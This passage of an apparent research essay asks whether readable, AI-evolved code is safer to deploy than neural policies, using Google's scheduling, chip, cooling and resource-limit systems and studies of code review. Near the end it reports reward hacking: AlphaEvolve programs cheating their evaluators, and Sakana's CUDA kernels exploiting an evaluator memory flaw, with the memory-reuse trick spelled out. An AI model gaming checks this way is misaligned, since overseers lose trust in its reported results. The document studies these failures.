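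*Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) argues for specialized rules. Its system, PolicySmith, evolves a scoring rule for a cache, using recorded requests from one machine at a time. Eight searches with a small model cost about $7 in total. The paper compared the evolved rules with standard algorithms, none of which was a neural network. Each rule matched or beat all of these algorithms on the recording it had evolved for, and one also won on 48% of the recordings in its collection. On average, though, that rule came second to GDSF, a human-designed algorithm published in 1998.

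That rule is about 20 lines long. It adds 20 points each time a program uses an item, subtracts the item's age divided by 300 and its size divided by 500, and then applies bonuses and penalties. A reader can compute a score from the code but can't tell from it why 300 works better than 200. Dwivedula and colleagues call such code more interpretable than a neural network, but they didn't test this claim on readers.

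The better evidence comes from a second experiment, on deployment, in which PolicySmith wrote rules for the Linux kernel that control how fast a computer sends data over a network. Linux has a verifier that inspects small programs before they may run inside the kernel. It accepted 63% of 100 candidates on the first attempt and another 19% after the model saw the error messages. One of the most common faults was a missing check for division by zero, which Google's published scheduling formula also lacks. Because an existing tool could inspect the code and reject unsafe versions automatically, the code here was useful without a human reader.

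### A learned model that only turns the knobs

S4-FIFO, the caching system in *Learning-Augmented Heuristics* (Xia, Nixon and colleagues, 2026), uses a simple written rule to decide what to discard and a learned model to choose the rule's settings. The rule is based on first in, first out (FIFO), which discards items in the order they arrived. S4-FIFO keeps new items in a small queue and moves the popular ones to a main queue. The settings include the size of the small queue and how many uses an item needs before it moves.

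The researchers trained the model on 4,140 recordings from production systems and tested it on 1,035 others. In each test, S4-FIFO used the first 20% of the requests to select one of 18 combinations of settings, which it kept for the rest. The main learned alternative, 3L-Cache, instead predicts when a program will next need individual items.

With large caches, S4-FIFO's average improvement over plain FIFO was 8% greater than 3L-Cache's. With small caches, 3L-Cache did slightly better, though it was 17 times slower in the simulator. The gap was much wider in bad cases. On its worst recording with a large cache, S4-FIFO missed 0.8% more often than plain FIFO, while 3L-Cache missed 8.8% more often.

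The results for hand-written rules in the same test do not support crediting this robustness to readability. The 2Q rule missed 4.3% more often than FIFO on its worst recording, and LIRS was one of the two worst algorithms tested, which missed between 20% and 72% more often. Xia and colleagues credit the robustness to the model's design. The model can pick only from a short list of tested settings, and its training penalized each wrong choice according to how many more misses it caused than the best settings would have. An operator could put the same limits on a neural network.

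S4-FIFO makes the result of learning easier to inspect. The model consists of 20 decision trees, each up to nine questions deep, and few people would want to trace a choice through all of them. But it outputs a setting such as "make the small queue 5% of the cache", which an operator can understand, question and override. To test interpretability, Xia and colleagues gave a language model a description of the workload and two possible settings, and it picked the better one 83% to 86% of the time. This suggests the settings relate sensibly to the workload, but they did not test operators.

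### Turning a network into a decision tree

An operator who likes a neural policy's decisions but wants something easier to inspect can also use distillation, which trains a simpler model to imitate the network. This reverses the first step of MLGO's training, in which a network learned to imitate a written heuristic. The simpler model is often a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a function is called from more than one place.

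Copying a policy is difficult because a small error can lead the tree into situations the network never faced. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018, lets the tree make decisions, records what the network would have done in each situation the tree reached, and retrains the tree on those records. It gives extra weight to situations where a wrong choice does more harm. The trees performed well on simple games and control tasks, and their form let the researchers prove some properties that would have been difficult to prove for the original networks. In 2020, Meng and colleagues applied similar methods to computer networking decisions, such as which video quality to stream, in a system called Metis and reported almost no loss of performance.

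Rudin's objection to explaining black boxes does not apply if the operator replaces the network with the tree, because the tree then makes the decisions and there is no second model for it to misrepresent. Lipton's point about size still applies, since a faithful copy of a complicated network may need hundreds of branches. S4-FIFO's trees are ordinary C++ code, so people can read them, but reading them would be a poor way to understand the model.

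Distillation can also give people ideas to build on. Gupta and colleagues describe Glider, a 2019 cache policy whose designers trained a large network offline, studied what it had learned, and used the findings to build a much simpler predictor for the hardware. AlphaEvolve's users skip the manual work of interpreting a network, but they also have no network to draw ideas from or compare their results against.

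Evolved code isn't limited by the performance of a teacher, as a distilled tree usually is. The two methods could be combined by starting the evolutionary search from a distilled tree. Magellan's search for speed improvements succeeded only when it started from a good rule. A tree distilled from Google's inlining network would be an obvious starting point to try, but Chen and colleagues do not report trying it.

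### Whether readability costs performance

For inlining, any performance lost by using readable code instead of a neural policy is too small to see in the published results. This makes it more believable that AlphaEvolve's scheduling code also performed at least as well as the neural policy it was compared with. It is also consistent with Rudin's view that simple models can match complex ones when the inputs are structured and meaningful, as counts of callers and instructions are. But the 4.27% result suggests that a network may make better use of the same information, and that evolved code matched it partly by finding more information to use.

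The caching results don't show whether choosing readable code over a neural policy makes performance worse. The learned policy that scored individual items did slightly better than the simpler design in small caches and worse in large ones, and the studies of evolved code did not compare it with a strong neural policy. In a processor cache, a network may require too much computation to be practical, however good its decisions are. None of these experiments covers a problem where a network could use much richer inputs, such as the full state of a data center.

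A fair test of inlining would retrain the network on current code, reward it for the size of the finished program, and give both methods the same inputs and computing budget. Trofin and colleagues trained their networks in 12 to 150 hours in 2021, so Google could probably run the experiment in about a week.

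## Neural policies and hard-to-read designs that were deployed anyway

Google has used other unreadable systems besides the inlining network. Neural networks have run the cooling in its data centers and laid out its TPUs, and a model made of 2,000 decision trees helps Borg place virtual machines. Their use suggests that readability does not decide what Google deploys. Google's accounts of these systems describe what engineers wanted before handing over control, and only some of those accounts include a readable model.

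### Neural control of cooling

In 2016, DeepMind and Google built a system that recommended settings for data-center cooling equipment. Operators reviewed the recommendations and carried them out by hand. They found this too much work and asked whether the system could act by itself. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the version that acts by itself.

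Every five minutes, the AI system takes readings from thousands of sensors. Deep neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the system chooses the combination predicted to use the least energy within a set of safety constraints. It discards low-confidence actions. The data center's local control system checks the chosen actions against its own limits before carrying them out. Operators can end AI control at any time, and the ordinary rules and heuristics then take over.

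Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, none of which requires anyone to understand the networks. They also call running data centers reliably "mission-critical", the phrase Novikov and colleagues later used to explain why the scheduler needed interpretable code. Google evidently accepted an opaque model in a mission-critical role when it could limit the model's actions and take back control.

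With those limits, Google kept the system within a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some energy savings for safety. Even so, cooling efficiency went from 12% better than the historical baseline at launch to about 30% better after nine months. Because the baseline is historical, changes in weather or equipment could explain part of the improvement.

One of the operators, Dan Fuenffinger, was impressed that the system had learned to exploit winter conditions, and said, "Rules don't get better over time, but AI does." *HardwareDx* (2026) similarly criticizes the hand-written rules that data centers use to diagnose broken machines as brittle. It describes a deployed model that took over this work and cut the average repair time by up to 18.3% in live tests. AlphaEvolve partly addresses these criticisms of rules, because an operator can rerun the search when conditions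 change and get a new rule that is still code.

Researchers have done little to make the decisions of such systems explainable. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a survey, finds that research on explainability is mature for power systems but has barely reached data centers, even though reviews list transparent decisions among the field's unsolved problems.

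### Chip layouts from reinforcement learning

AlphaChip, which lays out the blocks of circuitry on a chip, is a more direct challenge to Google's argument about readable code because it uses deep reinforcement learning, the method Google rejected for scheduling. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) reported that AlphaChip could produce a layout in under six hours that matched or beat human designs on power, performance and area.

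According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, AlphaChip's network starts from a blank grid, places one component at a time and receives a reward based on the finished layout. It is trained on blocks from earlier TPUs before it lays out new ones. Google used its layouts in Axion general-purpose processors and in three successive generations of TPU, with the network laying out more of the floorplan in each generation.

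Other researchers dispute how good the method is. A group at the University of California San Diego reported at a chip-design conference in 2023 that older techniques such as simulated annealing, a form of guided random search, often did better. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the critics had not run the method as published. They said the critics had skipped the practice stage, used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience and half as many GPUs, stopped training too early, and tested on chips unrepresentative of modern designs.

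The missing practice stage is a serious objection, since AlphaChip is supposed to improve with experience. But Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean all worked on AlphaChip, and the comparison Google DeepMind published for TPUs is with the company's human designers, so it cannot show whether a conventional program would have done as well. AlphaChip is therefore good evidence of what Google was willing to deploy, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning was the best tool.

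Engineers can evaluate an AlphaChip layout without knowing why the network put a block in a particular corner. Before the factory makes a chip, they can measure the wires, check that signals arrive on time and test the layout against the manufacturer's spacing rules. These checks are normal practice, though Google DeepMind doesn't describe its own. The finished chip doesn't contain the network. A scheduler, by contrast, makes new decisions all day, and engineers can't inspect them all in advance, so Google's trust in AlphaChip's layouts is weak evidence that it would trust an unreadable scheduler.

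AlphaChip is a much closer match for AlphaEvolve's circuit rewrite. In both cases, a network that nobody can read produced a design in a form that engineers already use, and they could check it without knowing where it came from.

### Predicting lifetimes inside Borg

Borg's lifetime model estimates how much longer each virtual machine will run. If Borg groups virtual machines likely to end at about the same time, more physical machines become completely empty. The model works inside the same scheduler as AlphaEvolve's formula, and in this case Google's engineers did ask for readability. Ling and colleagues write that models "had to be interpretable and explainable" before they could be used in production.

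They began with a lookup table that held a curve for each type of virtual machine, showing what share of past machines of that type were still running after a given time. An engineer could read any entry, but the table predicted poorly and took up too much space. Ling and colleagues compared it with other models on how well each predicted which virtual machines would last more than seven days.

| Model | Share of its "long-lived" predictions that were right | Share of long-lived machines it found | Score for ranking lifetimes (0.5 is chance) |
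|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table of survival curves | 38% | 38% | 0.73 |
| Linear survival model | 97% | 64% | 0.52 |
| Neural network | 99% | 58% | 0.73 |
| 2,000 decision trees | 99% | 70% | 0.84 |

Google chose the trees, which Ling and colleagues say offered the best combination of accuracy and explainability. Each tree can have up to 32 nodes and the whole model up to 64,000, so nobody could step through all of it, as Lipton's definition of simulatability requires. "Explainable" must have meant something looser here. Ling and colleagues report how strongly each input influences the model, which may be the kind of explanation the production engineers wanted.

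This is a rare case in which Google published figures for a more readable option that performed worse, and rejected it. The table was so much less accurate that Google could have valued readability and still rejected it. The case also doesn't show how much accuracy Google would give up to avoid a neural network, because the network was less accurate than the trees. As with AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule, the option Google called explainable also performed best.

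Google also limited the model's influence. NILAS, the version it put into production, estimates how much a new virtual machine would delay the moment when its host becomes empty. Borg uses this estimate only to choose between hosts that tie on every more important objective. Another version, LAVA, can make placements that the old scheduler would never have made. In simulation, LAVA raised the share of empty hosts by 6.5 percentage points, and NILAS raised it by 6.1. All the production results are for NILAS, but Ling and colleagues don't say that Google held LAVA back for safety.

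Engineers released the model gradually and watched how often its estimate broke a tie, how much memory it used and how long each scheduling pass took. In an early deployment, this monitoring exposed a bug in the code Borg used to call the model. The same bug could have occurred with a fully readable model.

### Autopilot and the people who had to agree

Google's Autopilot sets how much processor time and memory each job may use. Job owners used to set these limits themselves and usually asked for too much, because Borg can stop a task that exceeds its memory limit. Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues (2020) state in *Autopilot* that Autopilot's limits "must be explainable to the job owner".

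One version of Autopilot uses simple statistics on past usage. Its memory data has a half-life of 48 hours, so an owner can work out that a spike six days ago now counts for one-eighth of its original weight. The machine-learning version has many small models, each with its own rate of forgetting and safety margin. A model chooses the limit $L$ that minimizes

$$w_o\,o(L) + w_u\,u(L) + w_\Delta\,\Delta(L)$$

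where $o(L)$ and $u(L)$ are running counts of how often usage was above and below the limit, $\Delta(L)$ is 1 if the limit would change and 0 otherwise, and the three weights set the importance of each term. Autopilot then uses the model that would have had the lowest cost on the job's past usage, with a further penalty for switching models. An engineer can explain a limit by saying which model is in charge and what kind of job it suits. For example, a model that waits a long time before changing the limit suits a job whose usage jumps around.

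Jobs with manual limits left at least 46% of their memory allowance unused on average, compared with 31% under the simple statistics and 23% under machine learning. The methods were used on different jobs, so differences between the jobs may explain some of the gap. Rzadca and colleagues also tried more elaborate forecasting methods and found that most jobs didn't need them. They argue that users who configure such a system benefit more from settings with simple meanings and predictable effects. But when machine learning saved more memory than the simple statistics, Google used it for almost all of the 500 newly converted jobs in one sample.

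Autopilot needed explanations because Google had to persuade people outside the team that built it. Google could not move large production jobs to Autopilot without the job owners' explicit consent, and those owners would get the alerts if a limit was too low. Many would have wanted to know why their limit had changed. By contrast, nobody has to consent when Borg's scoring formula ranks one machine above another, and most job owners never see the score.

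Google won job owners' trust only partly through explanations. It tested each new method on old data, then alongside the live system without applying the method's recommendations, and then on a small group of users. Dashboards showed owners the limits Autopilot would have set for jobs it didn't yet control. Google eventually switched Autopilot on for all small jobs, with notice and the right to opt out, and met almost no resistance. By 2020, jobs under Autopilot accounted for over 48% of the fleet's resource use.

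The explanations didn't prevent every misdiagnosis. One team blamed Autopilot's memory limits for its program's crashes and took weeks to discover that the program was occasionally writing to the wrong part of memory.

People can understand the limit Autopilot chose without following all the calculations behind it, just as they can with the cache settings in Xia and colleagues' system.

### Restricted choices and checked results

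In each of these deployments, the surrounding system either offers the component only valid choices or lets engineers check its output before anything depends on it. This suggests a different explanation from Google's: a component becomes safe to deploy because it can't do anything invalid, whether or not anyone can read it.

| Component | What it decides | What limits or checks it | What can still go wrong |
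|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling control | Equipment settings | Two sets of safety limits and a human override | Wasted energy |
| AlphaChip | Positions of circuit blocks | Tests of the layout before manufacture | A slower or larger chip |
| Lifetime model | Ties between hosts | Borg's feasibility check and higher-ranked objectives | Fewer empty hosts |
| AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule | Ranking of machines | Borg's feasibility check | Stranded resources |
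| AlphaEvolve's tiling rule | Block sizes | A kernel whose mathematics stays fixed | Slower training |
| AlphaEvolve's circuit rewrite | The logic itself | Verification that the function is unchanged | Little or no saving |

The pattern fits readable and unreadable components equally well, and it explains why Google could deploy a neural network in one place while praising readable code in another. It also explains the deployment of the inlining network, which can make a program larger but not incorrect.

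Borg's feasibility check can't explain why Google chose code over a neural policy for scheduling, because it would have protected both options equally. Google must have had another reason to prefer the code, and better performance would have been enough. The published cases may also be unrepresentative, because companies rarely publish the systems they reject. Google may have turned down well-protected networks without disclosing them.

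### How engineers check that two circuits match

The circuit rewrite needed the strongest check in the table because AlphaEvolve changed the logic itself. Novikov and colleagues don't name the verification methods, but the standard one for this kind of change is equivalence checking, which uses software to prove that two circuits give the same output for every input.

Suppose a circuit outputs 1 if $a$ is 1, or if $a$ and $b$ are both 1. Someone proposes replacing it with a wire that carries $a$. The checker gives both versions the same inputs and adds a gate that outputs 1 whenever they disagree. A solver then searches for values of $a$ and $b$ that make this gate output 1. There are none, so the circuits are equivalent. If the proposal had been a wire carrying $b$, the solver would have returned a counterexample such as $a = 1$, $b = 0$.

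An engineer could check a circuit with two one-bit inputs by trying all four combinations by hand. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has $2^{64}$ possible inputs, or about 18 quintillion, which is far too many to simulate. The solver instead uses the structure of the logic to rule out large groups of inputs at once. It also looks for points in one circuit that always carry the same value as points in the other, so that it can compare the circuits piece by piece. Multipliers are notoriously hard for these solvers, and engineers often have to break the problem up or use specialized methods.

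The equivalence proof doesn't require anyone to understand the new circuit, so it could have verified even the design that Dean called counterintuitive. However, a circuit that passes equivalence checking keeps any mistake in the original, and a rewrite may be valid only under certain conditions. For example, if AlphaEvolve removed some bits because earlier parts of the chip always set them to zero, the checker would need that condition as an input, and an engineer would need to make sure it was true.

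### Machine-optimized code with a proof

A program called SLOTHY has optimized some of the low-level routines in s2n-bignum, Amazon's library of arithmetic for cryptography. SLOTHY starts from assembly code that a person has written clearly, then uses a constraint solver to reorder the instructions and reassign registers so that a particular chip spends less time waiting. The optimized code mixes together steps that the original kept apart and is much harder to follow.

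The library's routines are part of AWS-LC, the cryptographic library that Amazon uses in its own services. Amazon's engineers use HOL Light, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the final machine code gives the right answer for every permitted input. Reviewers therefore need to read the statement of what the code should compute rather than the optimized instructions, and to trust that the proof describes the processor's instructions accurately. Amazon also keeps the clear version because people still need something they can edit.

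Proofs like this would be harder for the attention code that AlphaEvolve sped up. Cryptographic routines use exact whole numbers, but attention uses floating-point numbers, which the processor rounds after each step. Adding the same three numbers in a different order can therefore give a slightly different total. An optimizer that reorders the additions may produce acceptable code whose results don't exactly match the original's, so someone has to decide how much difference to allow. Novikov and colleagues don't say what tolerance their experts used.

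### Valid decisions that waste resources

None of these checks measures how good a valid decision is. The scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources passes Borg's feasibility check, but a rule that stranded an extra 0.7% would pass it too.

Small mistakes can also add up. Ling and colleagues describe a model that misclassifies a long-lived virtual machine as short-lived 1% of the time. If the scheduler puts 70 supposedly short-lived virtual machines on a host over time, the chance that at least one will stay for months is $1 - 0.99^{70}$, or just over 50%. The host may then not become empty for months, even though every placement was valid.

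Microsoft faced this problem with its lifetime predictions. By Ling and colleagues' account, its best algorithm worked very well with perfect predictions but deteriorated quickly as the predictions got worse, so Microsoft deployed a less efficient version that tolerated errors better. Google's model updates its prediction while each virtual machine runs, so that Borg can correct earlier estimates. Both remedies reduce the harm from wrong predictions without requiring anyone to read the model.

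Operators can measure waste, but small losses are hard to detect. Ling and colleagues warn that workloads and capacity change constantly, so it is difficult to attribute a change in the figures to a new policy. When they tried NILAS on one whole pool of machines, stranded processor capacity fell by 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49% to 5.5%. Google would have needed more machines or a longer trial to detect a loss as small as AlphaEvolve's 0.7% gain.

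Readable code is most useful once an operator suspects waste and has to find the cause. Engineers reading AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule can see that it ignores job length and gives odd scores to jobs that request almost no processor time, and each of these suggests something specific to measure. With a neural policy, they would have to start from the bad placements and look for a pattern. Autopilot's developers worked partly this way, studying the jobs for which a new method did unusually badly, and found both programming errors and unintended effects of the algorithms.

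### Searching for inputs that defeat a heuristic

Software can also search for costly decisions before a rule goes live. MetaOpt, the Microsoft tool that exposed a weakness in a traffic-routing heuristic, looks for the input $x$ that solves

$$\max_{x \in X}\,\bigl[H(x) - \mathrm{OPT}(x)\bigr]$$

where $X$ is the set of allowed inputs, $H(x)$ is the cost of the heuristic's solution and $\mathrm{OPT}(x)$ is the lowest possible cost.

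For example, suppose each machine has 10 units of memory and jobs needing 4, 4, 6 and 6 units arrive in that order. First fit puts both small jobs on one machine, leaving 2 units that neither large job can use, so it needs three machines. Pairing each small job with a large one needs only two. A search over all sequences of four jobs would find cases like this one. If the solver also proves that no sequence is worse, the operator knows the most that first fit can waste on inputs of that size. A solver that stops early still gives the operator a bad case to study, but there may be worse ones.

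Microsoft's *Robusta* builds this search into the design of new heuristics. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve rely on scores from simulations, but Robusta first looks for inputs on which a heuristic does badly. A tool, XPlain, identifies what those inputs have in common. In the example above, it might report that small jobs had filled a machine just enough to keep large ones out. A language model uses the explanation to suggest improvements, which guide an evolutionary search or reinforcement learning. Robusta can also produce separate heuristics for different kinds of input.

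For this work, whether software can analyze the code matters more than whether people can read it. MetaOpt needs a mathematical description of the heuristic, while another tool, MetaEase, analyzes the code directly. Software can also analyze a small neural network, because engineers can translate it into equations that a solver accepts. The analysis gets harder as the program or network grows.

Microsoft says Robusta lets operators design heuristics that are guaranteed to perform well, but its own list of unsolved problems shows that this is still a goal. Researchers still need to measure how far the new heuristics fall short of the best possible solution and to extend explanations from small problems to large ones. Google would have the same problem with scale for its scheduling rule. A solver might find the worst sequence of ten jobs for five machines, but the rule could perform even worse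 in a cell of 10,000 machines where jobs come and go all day.

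## Whether people catch more errors in systems they can read

Software can search for inputs that defeat a rule, but engineers still have to notice when a live rule misbehaves, find the cause and decide whether to keep it. Google's argument depends on engineers doing this better when they can read the rule. No one appears to have published a test of this on schedulers. Researchers have tested parts of the idea with other people and other systems, and being able to read the system often helped less than one would expect.

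### Apartment prices from a visible formula

The cleanest test kept a model's predictions the same and changed only whether people could see its formula. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 paid online workers. Participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments using a model that multiplied each feature, such as floor area, by a fixed amount and added up the results. Some saw the formula and others saw only the predicted price. The formula used either two features or eight.

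In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who were given a model also had to guess what it would predict. Those who saw the two-feature formula guessed best, which made it the easiest to simulate, in Lipton's terms. Judging by the test statistics, their advantage was about 0.9 standard deviations, a large effect.

Then participants saw an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see that figure corrected the prediction about 0.2 standard deviations less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average, gave the same result with a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. On ordinary apartments, people followed the short visible formula no more closely than the hidden eight-feature one, although following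 it would have made their estimates more accurate.

Two more experiments suggest why. In one, 1,000 people priced every apartment themselves before they learned that there was a model, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared. In the other, 800 people saw the model first, and the disadvantage returned, except when a message pointed out the odd mix of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers in the formula distracted people from noticing that the apartment was strange. The harm therefore seems easy to prevent, but seeing the formula did not help people correct the mistake in any of the four experiments.

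The paper's best evidence for readable models comes from the researchers' own work. They designed the three-bathroom apartment by reading the formula and noticing it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they say this kind of analysis would have been harder with a black box. They had plenty of time, were looking for a weakness and could choose any input they liked. An engineer who reviews a scheduling rule before release is in much the same position, but one who watches live placements with the formula on the screen is closer to the participants.

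### Readability scores and understanding

An operator might try to get understandable code by scoring each candidate program for readability during the search. AlphaEvolve's users can already have a language model grade simplicity. The grade is only useful if it reflects how well people understand the program, and automatic measures have a poor record of doing so.

*Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019) compared 121 measures with 444 evaluations by 63 developers. The measures covered the code itself (such as length and nesting), its documentation and the developer's experience. Developers said whether they understood a snippet, and those who said yes then answered three questions to test their understanding. No single measure correlated significantly with either their claims or their answers. Combining the measures worked somewhat better,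 but not well enough for practical use. *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (2025) reports that earlier research of this kind found only small correlations.

Scalabrino and colleagues give an example of four short lines of code that fetch a web cookie and attach it to a request. A developer who doesn't know the library can't tell whether the fetch might return nothing or raise an error, even though the names are clear and the code would score well on any readability formula. Google's scheduling rule has a similar gap, because the meaning of "free" memory depends on code outside the function.

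People's ratings are also a weak measure of how easy code is to understand. In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026) had five senior engineers agree on a ranking of eight snippets by difficulty, and gave the same snippets to 44 students. The ranking agreed best with the time students needed to work out what a snippet would do with a given input. It agreed only weakly with the students' ratings, and not at all with their performance on questions about syntax, such as how many loops there were. With only eight snippets, the order of the measures matters more than the exact correlations.

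Readability ratings also depend on who the reader thinks wrote the code. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review the same four snippets under randomly assigned labels. The engineers rated identical code as less readable when the label said the author was junior. Labels saying the author had used AI made no detectable difference.

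A simplicity grade may still make evolved programs shorter, which is useful. But to find out whether engineers understand a program, an operator should test how accurately and quickly they can predict its output.

### Finding faults in AI-written code

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports an experiment on the task closest to reviewing a short evolved rule. Its 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, each judged ten assertions written by language models. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a function's result is right. The programmers recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the faulty ones. Their confidence was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 for both kinds.

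One function in the experiment returns the numbers that two lists have in common, without repeats. Given the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, it should return a single 1. The faulty assertion expected two 1s, so it would have failed on the correct answer. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion noticed the fault, although it was a single short statement in ordinary Python.

The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the faulty ones, so they weren't just guessing. If there were equal numbers of each, they would be right about 61% of the time. Their experience with programming, Python or assertions did not predict how well they did.

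Comments explaining the assertions did not improve accuracy, even when exact. Comments that left out part of what the assertion checked were worse than exact ones, and they raised confidence from 3.99 with no comment to 4.25. This result is a reason to take the misleading variable names in Google's scheduling rule seriously. In a follow-up, ten more programmers thought aloud. When they relied on intuition, they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases. When they decided an assertion was faulty, they had usually worked through a specific example that broke it.

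Familiarity with the code matters too. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), 35 students, academics and developers wrote one short program by hand and produced another with a chatbot. For a third, they read only the description of what it should do. The researchers then planted four or five faults in each program, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, and asked participants to find them without running the code.

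| Program | Faults found | Estimated time per fault | Share of marked faults that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds | 2.4% |
| Produced with a chatbot | 80% | 41.6 seconds | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds | 12.7% |

An evolved rule resembles the unseen program because the engineers who run it didn't write it. Oertel and colleagues told participants what each program was supposed to do, so the participants could compare the code with a correct answer. Engineers can't do this with a scheduling rule, because no document specifies what score it should give a machine. An engineer who finds a plus sign in the formula can't look up whether it should be a minus.

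Believing that AI wrote the code doesn't necessarily make reviewers more thorough. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners reviewing human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as generated by a language model. The practitioners looked at labelled code for longer, by up to 60% for more complex passages, but their eye movements showed no closer reading. The researchers planted faults but did not score whether anyone found them. Butler and colleagues don't report detection rates either, but they mention that some engineers left no comments on code with planted bugs, so the team made at least one comment compulsory.

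AI reviewers have not solved this problem so far. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which AI-written reviews helped expert developers find more minor problems but did not increase the number of serious problems they found or save them time. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) drew on 24 interviews and 2,590 survey responses from one large software company and found that AI-assisted authoring increased the burden on reviewers.

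Software researcher Markus Borg (2025) found more encouraging evidence in a two-phase experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, some participants added a feature to a web application with an AI assistant and others did so without one. New participants then extended the resulting code by hand, and whether AI had helped write it made no significant difference. AI involvement does not by itself make code hard to take over. But human developers had shaped all of that code as they worked, while AlphaEvolve keeps whatever code scores well.

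### How mathematicians use AlphaEvolve's programs

The Google DeepMind study *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve to run more than 2,300 experiments over three months on problems they chose. They ranged from people who rarely write code to proficient Python programmers.

They rarely judged a result by reading the program, which could be more than 1,000 lines long. Instead, they looked at the chart of scores, the mathematical object the program produced (such as a set of points) and pictures of that object. Short AI-written summaries were vague but helped them decide which programs to examine more closely. Some read the code when they suspected it contained a new idea they could use elsewhere. One let a search run longer to see "whether simpler ones might emerge".

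The mathematicians' main difficulty was reward hacking, in which a program raises its score without doing what the user wants. One program defined a new kind of list and changed what its length meant. A participant said that often, when an experiment seemed to be going well, "it was cheating". An automated critic checked each setup for known loopholes before the search began, but new ones still turned up during the run. The mathematicians typically corrected the evaluator and started again. They also struggled to tell dozens of slightly different experiments apart.

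Bäuerle and colleagues, who include Novikov and Vũ from the original AlphaEvolve team, did not count how many hacks people caught or missed, and no group worked with unreadable output. Mathematicians can also often check a set of points directly and discard the program, whereas a scheduling rule has to keep running. The study is still useful evidence about length, because experts who had the full code chose quicker ways to judge it when it ran to 1,000 lines. Google's engineers could easily read all seven lines of the scheduling rule, but that is little evidence that they would read a longer one.

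### Sakana AI's CUDA kernels

In February 2025, the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search, as AlphaEvolve does, to write faster kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming language for its graphics processors. The headline claim was a speedup of 10 to 100 times over ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building neural networks. The abstract, which Keshwani reproduces in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, reported improvements on 186 of 250 tasks with a median speedup of only 1.52 times, though some operations had speedups of 50 times or more.

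Robert Tjarko Lange and colleagues at Sakana released the best kernels with their report, and a dataset of all the kernels the system had discovered. Anyone who knew CUDA could read them, and running them required only a suitable processor.

Outsiders caught errors in the kernels from Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer within days. In a statement preserved on Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* page, Sakana thanked readers "like @main_horse" for testing the kernels and discovering that the system had found a way to cheat. *Import AI 401* (Clark, 2025), a newsletter from the following days, also describes a Twitter user examining some of the kernels. According to a news report reposted in Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, one user measured a threefold slowdown instead of a speedup, and Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI, wrote that Sakana's original code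 was subtly wrong.

Sakana confirmed the problem in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. It said that its evaluator had a memory flaw, which the system had sometimes used to bypass the correctness check. The system could also exploit weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologized for the oversight, strengthened its evaluator and began revising the paper.

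*KernelBench v0.1*, from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, which made the benchmark Sakana used, shows how such an exploit can work. It describes a common form of reward hacking in which a kernel does nothing and reuses memory. Suppose the evaluator computes the right answer with trusted code and then releases the memory that held it. The new kernel's output is allocated the same memory, with the old answer still there. The evaluator reads the right answer and records an enormous speedup because the kernel finished almost at once.

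Sakana's kernels were readable in the sense that matters to Google, since they were in a language that specialists use every day, but Sakana still published false results. It did not say in its statement who had reviewed the fastest kernels, though a hundredfold speedup was reason enough to inspect them. Readable code helps people catch errors only if someone with the right knowledge reads the relevant part, and a passing test makes that seem unnecessary.

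The case also supports publishing code. Outsiders traced the false speedups to a cause within days because they had the kernels and could run them. By Sakana's account, the outsiders found the flaw by testing, so measurement probably helped as much as reading the code. Google's scheduling rule had a safeguard that Sakana's kernels lacked, because Google measured the rule's effect on live machines as well as in the evaluator. Similar cheating occurs in other systems. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* analyzes thousands of attempts by three frontier models to optimize kernels and algorithms, and treats such cheating as a central way these systems fail.

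### Warranted trust and mere confidence

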